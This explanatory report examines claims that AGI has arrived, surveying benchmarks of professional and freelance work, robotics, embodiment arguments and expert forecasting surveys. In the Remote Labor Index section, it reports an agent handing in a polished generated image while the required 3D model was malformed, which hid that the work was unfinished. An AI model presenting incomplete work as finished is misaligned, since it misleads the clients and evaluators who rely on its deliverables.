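After Astra's release, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Huang had already said the same in the spring, before Astra's release, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%.

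The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra did very well on some, such as hard mathematics, but nobody had tried it on others. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about fluid flow in the same month, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to check it.

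Others have said more clearly what they mean by AGI.

| Who | Has AGI arrived? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Yes, by 2023 | A model can do an open-ended range of things that nobody directly trained it to do |
| Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues | Yes, before Astra | Abilities about as broad and deep as a person's, by any process and with some failures |
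| ARC Prize | Not shown | The ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently |
| Gary Marcus | No | Success at eight of ten very different and demanding tasks |
| Ben Goertzel | Doubtful | Creativity, as well as breadth |

Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas bases his view on the idea that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to almost everything else. People are different, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such division between language and reasoning. His standard requires only range, so a model can meet it while doing most things badly.

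In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks argued that people credit one another with general intelligence for what they can do, without demanding perfection or expertise in everything, and that machines deserve the same treatment. This is the behavioural criterion, and it is a fair objection to critics who treat any mistake as disqualifying. But it leaves open how large a gap, such as GPT-5's in memory, a general intelligence may have.

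Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had written for a bet. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it can do this. Others are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten. Someone who fails Marcus's test may still be generally intelligent, so the test is better suited to recognising a superhuman system than to ruling out a human-level one.

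Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not have done himself, though more slowly, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system that matched all of Goertzel's abilities and worked faster would already be at the human level, so his doubt must rest mostly on creativity.

ARC Prize's position is the most consistent with its own definition. Chollet said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and the foundation accepts that this happened. It declines to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while its definition requires acquiring "any skill a human can", which covers far more than games. Mike Knoop, another founder, wrote that the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

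The reports on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this caution is justified. It scored 100% on games whose goal the player has to work out. But the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found it brilliant at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. Inferring the aim of a small, tidy game may be a different skill from inferring what a person means.

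OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work, gives Brockman little support either. EconoTimes (2026) notes that Astra's two scores do not show whether the model meets that definition, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require original ideas. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the new test is not necessarily an example of the AI effect. A more serious worry is whether ordinary people will be able to do the new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 could serve as a test of human-level learning because its designers removed any game that fewer than two in ten people could finish. If they relax that rule for ARC-AGI-4, a machine could fail the test and still be as inventive as most people.

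## Performance on human jobs, at a screen and in the physical world

OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most direct way to test for it is to give machines tasks that people do for pay. Two tests do this for work at a computer, and their results seem to conflict. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on one test but completed 6% of the projects on the other.

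### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of professional work. The test covers 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and estate agents, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Brand and Burnham (2026), comparing such tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, count 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average.

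In one of them, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file. Experts then compare this file with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

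OpenAI usually counts ties as wins, so a model that is level with people, winning as often as it loses, will score more than 50%. If experts call a tie in 20% of comparisons, it will score 60%. In February 2026 the best score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. By April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts therefore preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's about 15% of the time.

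These are OpenAI's own figures, and it has since reported a different measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Brand and Burnham, an AI judge in that version compares models' work only with other models' work, never with a person's. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which on the usual Elo scale means that the judge would prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time. That is a large improvement in under three months, but it doesn't show how Sol compares with an account manager. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than Sol, needing 24 turns per task instead of 45.

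Training on the public tasks may have raised some scores. Mercor, a company that sells tests and training data to AI developers, scored models on the 220 public tasks and on an extended set. xAI's Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 78.6% to 65.3%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five leading models on the public tasks and the highest on the extended set. Training on the public tasks could explain this pattern, but the new tasks could also be harder in ways that suit Fable 5. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that people need new tests.

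### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on projects that clients had already paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers submitted 550 projects, and the researchers kept 240. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raised the average to 29 hours. The median price was $200.

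An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In less than eight months, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These results predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

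The sixfold rise since the launch is a result of both better models and better working conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the latest round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because its output costs more.

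In one project, the client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs around the stone were crude and rounded. The Center published three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and said none would pass as finished work.

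### Why the scores differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals write them, based on their own work | Freelancers supply projects that clients paid for |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judgement | Experts choose the better work or call a tie | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept it |
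| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Differences in how the two tests judge work probably explain little of this gap. In both, people compare the machine's work with a professional's, and equally good work counts in the machine's favour.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the projects that had taken people longest, although Brand and Burnham had earlier thought that length partly explained the agents' failures. Agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as playtesting a real-time game. Time horizons, which rate a model by the length of task it can complete, are therefore poorly suited to this kind of work.

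The kind of output matters more, because most GDPval tasks end in a document and language models are best at text. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can look at or listen to, so it is weighted heavily towards design and multimedia. Scale Labs found that agents' successes in the early rounds were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, the last two of which are close to what GDPval tests.

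Many freelance projects also have several parts that all have to work. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. If an agent had a 75% chance of getting each of the six parts right, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶). An evaluator who saw one part at a time would think the agent fairly competent, but the client would reject most of its projects. In the early rounds, the most common fault was amateurish work, which affected 46% of the failed projects, while 36% were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, for example because a house changed shape between two views.

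Some failures are hard to notice. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. When the Center tried an AI agent as the judge, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so ratings from AI judges, such as those in GDPval-AA, may be better for comparing models than for deciding whether their work is good enough to sell.

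Both scores can therefore be accurate for the work they cover, but neither test covers a representative sample of what people do for a living. GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories, including work that requires talking to the client. Other tests of computer work give results in between. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields. It also reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1% two months earlier.

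### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as a quote for a client. A job is a continuing responsibility that produces tasks. An account manager, for example, has to notice that a client's order has shrunk, find out why, remember that a colleague promised a discount in March, and decide whether to send a new quote. She also has to deal with the consequences if the quote is wrong.

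GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test only tasks, not whole jobs. As Brand and Burnham point out, an agent gets one fixed set of instructions with everything it needs, works alone, and hands in one result. It cannot ask the client questions or learn from the client's first reaction. Much of the difficult work is done by the time someone has written such clear instructions.

APEX-Agents, another test by Mercor, uses tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, in which the agent has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished files and papers from unrelated projects. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take an expert only about two hours. But the tasks were deliberately made hard for models, so the messy files may not be the reason for the low score.

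Machines may take over a job gradually without ever passing a test of the whole job. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how models did on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that models mostly improve steadily across many tasks at once and seldom jump from useless to excellent on a few. The account manager might hand her quotes to a model one year and her complaint letters the next. She would keep her title but spend more of her day deciding what to delegate and checking the results, as Brand and Burnham expect if models master these tests.

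It is hard to judge from the tests whether the rest of a job is a small part of it or most of it. Measurements of people who already use AI are more informative.

### What happens when people use AI at work

Software development is a good field for studying AI's effect on work because developers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types increased coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180%.

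The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers with AI started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software than those without it. Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for the unsupervised agents, which cannot release software themselves, so 140% is probably a better comparison for the 30% than 180%.

They blame the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Suppose, for illustration, that a release takes 100 hours, 40 for writing code and 60 for everything else. If AI makes the writing 2.4 times as fast, an increase of 140%, those 40 hours become 17. The release now takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 100 ÷ 77 = 1.3 times as many, an increase of 30%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 60 hours would limit the increase to 67%.

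App stores have also received many more new apps since early 2025, without a matching increase in downloads or reviews. This is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because people have limited time for apps and might not download more even if many of the new ones were excellent.

In research, AI agents may be limited mainly by their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and would have succeeded on both questions if judged only on code and completed experiments, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have judged the results harshly because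 they had already answered the questions in their own way.

Clients' behaviour is another kind of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours than others. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the subject, but if the finding is right, clients who want AI are still hiring people to work with it.

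These results don't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires highly autonomous systems. But they are also weak evidence of what models cannot do, since companies may keep a human reviewer out of habit, for legal reasons, or because nobody has yet redesigned the process. A team could get better evidence by letting agents review and release the code as well, and then comparing the number of faults.

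### Moravec's paradox

None of these tests included physical work. Physical jobs such as cleaning, nursing, electrical work and cooking make up a large share of the world's paid work, and machines have had much more trouble with them than with office work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He noted that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This seems paradoxical because people find draughts hard and walking easy, and assume that a machine will too.

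Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain systems involved until they work without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it. A task that feels easy may therefore be extremely complicated. Someone who picks up a wet glass has to judge its distance, shape their grip before touching it, and squeeze harder as soon as it begins to slip.

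This explains why people misjudge the difficulty, but it does not show that the difficulty is permanent. A lack of data may also explain why robots struggle. Developers can train a language model on a vast amount of existing text, but nobody has kept a comparable record of physical movements, such as how hard fingers press on a wet glass. If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly once companies collect enough of it. Moravec himself expected machines to catch up as computers grew more powerful.

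### Harnad's robotic test

Turing's interrogator and witness communicate by typing, so his test leaves out everything that Moravec thought was hard. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a test that included it. In the Total Turing Test he described in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the candidate is a robot that must deal with objects and people, as well as words, so well that nobody could tell it from a person by what it does.

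To explain his reason, Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters that the learner did not understand. To understand any of them, the learner would have to connect at least some words directly to things, by seeing and handling them. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and thought that a machine that could only exchange text had not solved it.

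He also thought that a robot would escape Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle could imagine doing all of a text program's work himself and still understanding no Chinese. But the robot also has to recognise a bear through its camera. If Searle looks at the picture, he sees a bear and knows what the Chinese word for it means. If he doesn't look, he is no longer doing everything the robot does, so his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the robot fails to understand it.

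Searle had rejected a similar idea in 1980. He said the camera's signal would reach the man in the room as more symbols, which the man could process without knowing they came from a camera. This is true of the numbers a digital camera produces. Harnad's answer depends on treating the camera as part of whatever understands, which is close to the systems reply.

Both sides can agree that a robot that passed Harnad's test would have shown more than a chatbot. But the test also requires more than some people can do. A person who becomes completely paralysed would fail it only because they can't move, and would plainly still be intelligent.

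### Robots in unfamiliar places

A video of a robot loading a dishwasher usually doesn't show whether the robot had practised in that kitchen, how many attempts failed, or whether a person was controlling it. Results from 2025 show how much each of these matters.

Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data. The model controlled wheeled robots with two arms as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms. After training on about a hundred other places, it did roughly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. The chores, though, were of familiar kinds, such as putting dishes in a sink, and the robots still made mistakes.

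The company's next model, π\*0.6, was more reliable at a few jobs. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for a factory. It had first practised those jobs, with human operators taking control to correct its mistakes. Together, the two models suggest that robots could by then cope with a new room or work dependably for hours, but that dependable work still needed practice at the specific job.

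Doing many different tasks reliably was harder. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest in a simulated house, the winning system scored 26% over 50 household tasks. The score included partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the organisers had supplied 10,000 human demonstrations for training.

Robots can also still need human help after they leave the laboratory. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household robot. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, an employee wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it during every chore she saw. 1X planned to have remote operators guide customers' robots through chores the robots had not yet learned.

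Robots may have improved a lot since then, as language models did on ARC-AGI-3 within a few months. To judge a newer robot, we would need to know its success rate in places it had never been and how many minutes of human help it needed per hour of work. One operator could look after at most ten robots that each needed six minutes of help an hour. A robot that needed help for the full hour would be remote-controlled, and its success would be evidence of the operator's intelligence.

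### Seeing

Robots lack some visual skills as well as manual ones. In January 2026, *BabyVision* tested models on basic visual skills that children acquire before or alongside language, such as spotting small differences and following a line through a tangle. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. The model also did worse than six-year-olds, although it could answer difficult questions about science.

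Later models have improved quickly at some visual tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which requires a model to find the right button or menu in a crowded screenshot of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of reading the sheet music of string quartets, where 1 is a perfect transcription, Sol scored 0.19 and Astra 0.84, so a claim in July that models could not read a musical score would have been out of date by September.

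But people designed screens and sheet music to be read. They are flat, sharp and full of standard symbols, and a developer can generate as many practice examples as needed, with correct answers. A kitchen at night may have shadows, reflections and a knife half hidden under a cloth. High scores on screen tasks are good evidence that a model can operate software, which is useful for office work, but weaker evidence that it has the general visual ability *BabyVision* was meant to test. Running Astra on that test would be a better check.

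### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their score, though they include vision and hearing. In Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, physical ability would make a system more general but is not required.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that one can separate the two so neatly. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she listed "Intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. Her argument draws on research into embodied cognition.

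1. People understand many abstract ideas through physical experience. They grasp a point, give someone a warm welcome, and watch prices rise.
2. Some psychological and neuroscientific evidence suggests that these are more than figures of speech, and that thinking relies on the same systems as perceiving and moving.
3. If so, removing the body from human intelligence does not leave a complete "cognitive" part that engineers could build separately.

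Those who limit AGI to cognitive tasks can reply that a paralysed mathematician can still prove theorems and give advice, so movement cannot be necessary for intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who would require a robot to pass Harnad's test, but a less complete answer to Mitchell. Most paralysed people spent years moving around first, and even those who have never moved have had a living body with hunger, pain and touch.

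Mitchell's argument is also about how people come to understand things. If it is right, a machine without a body is unlikely to think in a human-like way. It might still perform at the human level, since it could learn about warmth and weight from text, pictures and video instead. Language models' success at office work is some evidence that a machine can learn a lot this way. Even so, the limited definition isn't necessarily the natural one. A system that did every desk job perfectly would still be unable to change a hospital bed, and a definition that mentions "most economically valuable work" includes a great deal of such physical work unless someone deliberately excludes it.

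One could test how much of the difficulty with physical work is cognitive by having a person carry out a model's instructions. A person with a phone camera would cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen, doing exactly what the model said and adding no judgement of their own. In a second set of trials, another person would give the instructions instead. If dinners went wrong more often under the model's instructions, robot hardware could not explain the difference.

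## What experts and forecasting panels predict

Tests can only measure machines that exist, so researchers have asked experts and practised forecasters when machines might match people at everything. The answers range from "already" to the next century, but the respondents often had different events in mind.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents have to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them, and to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

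The latest survey answers date from December 2024, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042.

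| Survey | Year with even odds | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The researchers' predicted date moved 19 years earlier between the first survey and the last, from 2061 to 2042. Because eight years also passed between those surveys, the predicted wait shortened by 27 years. More than half of the 19-year change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

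### How many answers become one date

No single respondent has to believe in 2042. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they combined the answers of 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. The team fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three pairs. The curve supplies that person's probability for every other year.
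3. For each year, the team averages everybody's probabilities. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Here is how the method would treat three imaginary researchers, whose own even-odds dates are 2030, 2040 and 2150.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| Researcher B | 23% | 50% | 68% | 79% |
| Researcher C | 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
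| **Average** | **24%** | **45%** | **55%** | **61%** |

The average of the curves reaches 50% in about 2045. The median of the three dates is 2040, and the mean is 2073. Averaging the curves prevents C from moving the result much by naming an even later year, because a probability can't go below zero. But a reader who sees only "2045" would not know that one of the three expects to wait more than a century.

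The real answers were just as scattered. The 2023 curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues could estimate this average more precisely than the one for 2022, but they warn that this was because more people had answered, not because people agreed more. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a later report by Tom Adamczewski, who published code for trying other ways of combining the 2023 answers.

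### What a change of wording does

Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, which they defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These dates seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

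Commenting on this gap, thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect to have machines that do everything better than people and then leave them idle for generations. Slow adoption is not a legitimate explanation, because both questions told respondents to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions:

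- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go.

Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has pictured "tasks" in general. In the 2024 survey, the forecast date for automating all occupations was 2098, still 56 years later than the date for tasks.

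The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents estimated when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach a given level, such as 50%. The other half estimated how likely it was within a given number of years, such as 20. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, while the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057.

The answers about high-level machine intelligence also don't fit well with the answers about specific tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average.

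Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. A researcher who had worked out when machines would reach human level would be unlikely to double the wait because the question was worded differently. Changes in the answers to one question, worded the same way each time, are more informative than any single date. Between 2022 and 2023, the main forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier. These changes are also an imperfect guide, since the forecast for occupations had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022.

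### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, repeatedly questions the same group of people, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

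The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system has to:

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one who is better than 90% of colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation
- do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each of those occupations
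- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but only seven in ten translators would not qualify. A footnote to the results describes the event more loosely, as exceeding the best human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put it at 80%. The panelists then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

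News reports overstate the experts' confidence when they give 2050 without mentioning the assumption that human-like general intelligence will eventually arrive. Multiplying the 80% chance that it ever arrives by the 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate questions.

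A vote is a practical way to settle a question that has no agreed test, but it delays the answer by an unknown amount of time. Panelists who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI might still disagree about its successors long after those systems have met the written definition.

Experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a report on the panel's first surveys, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. On one question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a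 review of the field, the most confident quarter of experts put the chance at about 81% or more and the least confident quarter at about 30% or less.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and build a public record, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
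| Turing test | A typed conversation good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Two hours of text, images and audio, with judges who ask hard questions in order to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
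| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, each at the first attempt |
| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
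| Median forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both medians come from Metaculus's own list of questions, and each combines the forecasts of well over a thousand people. The site's forecasters had brought their forecasts forward much faster than the researchers had. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

The two Metaculus questions include Turing tests of very different difficulty. Jones and Bergen's typed games resemble the test in the weaker question, though Metaculus would decide whether they meet its condition. The stronger question's two-hour test with images and audio would be much harder to fake.

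Some of the conditions have little to do with ability. The training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT papers, which would disqualify the model even if it were excellent at mathematics. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a developer that can sell a system to law firms has little reason to teach it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The 2028 median is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will train and test a system on these tasks.

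The "general" question is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because it requires a robot. It is easier in other ways, since a machine could assemble the car, pass the exams and hold a good conversation without being able to do an accountant's job. These differences may explain part of the 18-year gap between the 2032 and 2050 forecasts.

### Whether more of the same would be enough

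Researchers can doubt that current methods will produce AGI without predicting when it will arrive. For a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches with more data, larger models and more computing power would yield AGI. About 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely.

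This result is evidence about which methods might lead to AGI, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. Companies have never relied only on enlarging the same model. They have also trained models to reason at length and use tools, and it is unclear whether respondents in early 2025 would have counted all of these methods as current approaches.

A small poll from October 2026 shows that people can doubt the methods and still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks the systems were not originally trained for.

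| When will AGI arrive? | Share | Is a fundamental breakthrough needed? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | Yes | 52.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% | | |

About 68 of the 103 respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and the rest gave later dates or no clear answer. About 54 thought AGI needed a breakthrough. These two groups total 122, so if everyone answered both questions, at least about 19 people held both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

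The poll can't be taken to represent the field because it is too small and gives too little information about who chose to answer. Its definition is also much weaker than AI Impacts', requiring "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every task". That difference alone could put most of the answers decades before 2042 or 2098, even if both groups of respondents agreed about the technology.

### Individual forecasts

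The heads of AI companies mostly give earlier dates than survey respondents do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030. In October, Tom's Guide reports, he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that it could be two to three years away, which would be 2028 or 2029. In ten months he had brought his earliest date forward by about two years and his latest by about six.

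*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help. This would not count as AGI by most definitions, because a system might excel at AI research but be unable to do other work, such as calming an angry customer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and AI research by 2027. By January 2026 the group expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays an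 article in *The Guardian*. Kokotajlo said his own estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

In November 2026 the group moved its dates forward again. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes its new forecasts:

- A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. One member of the group, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030.
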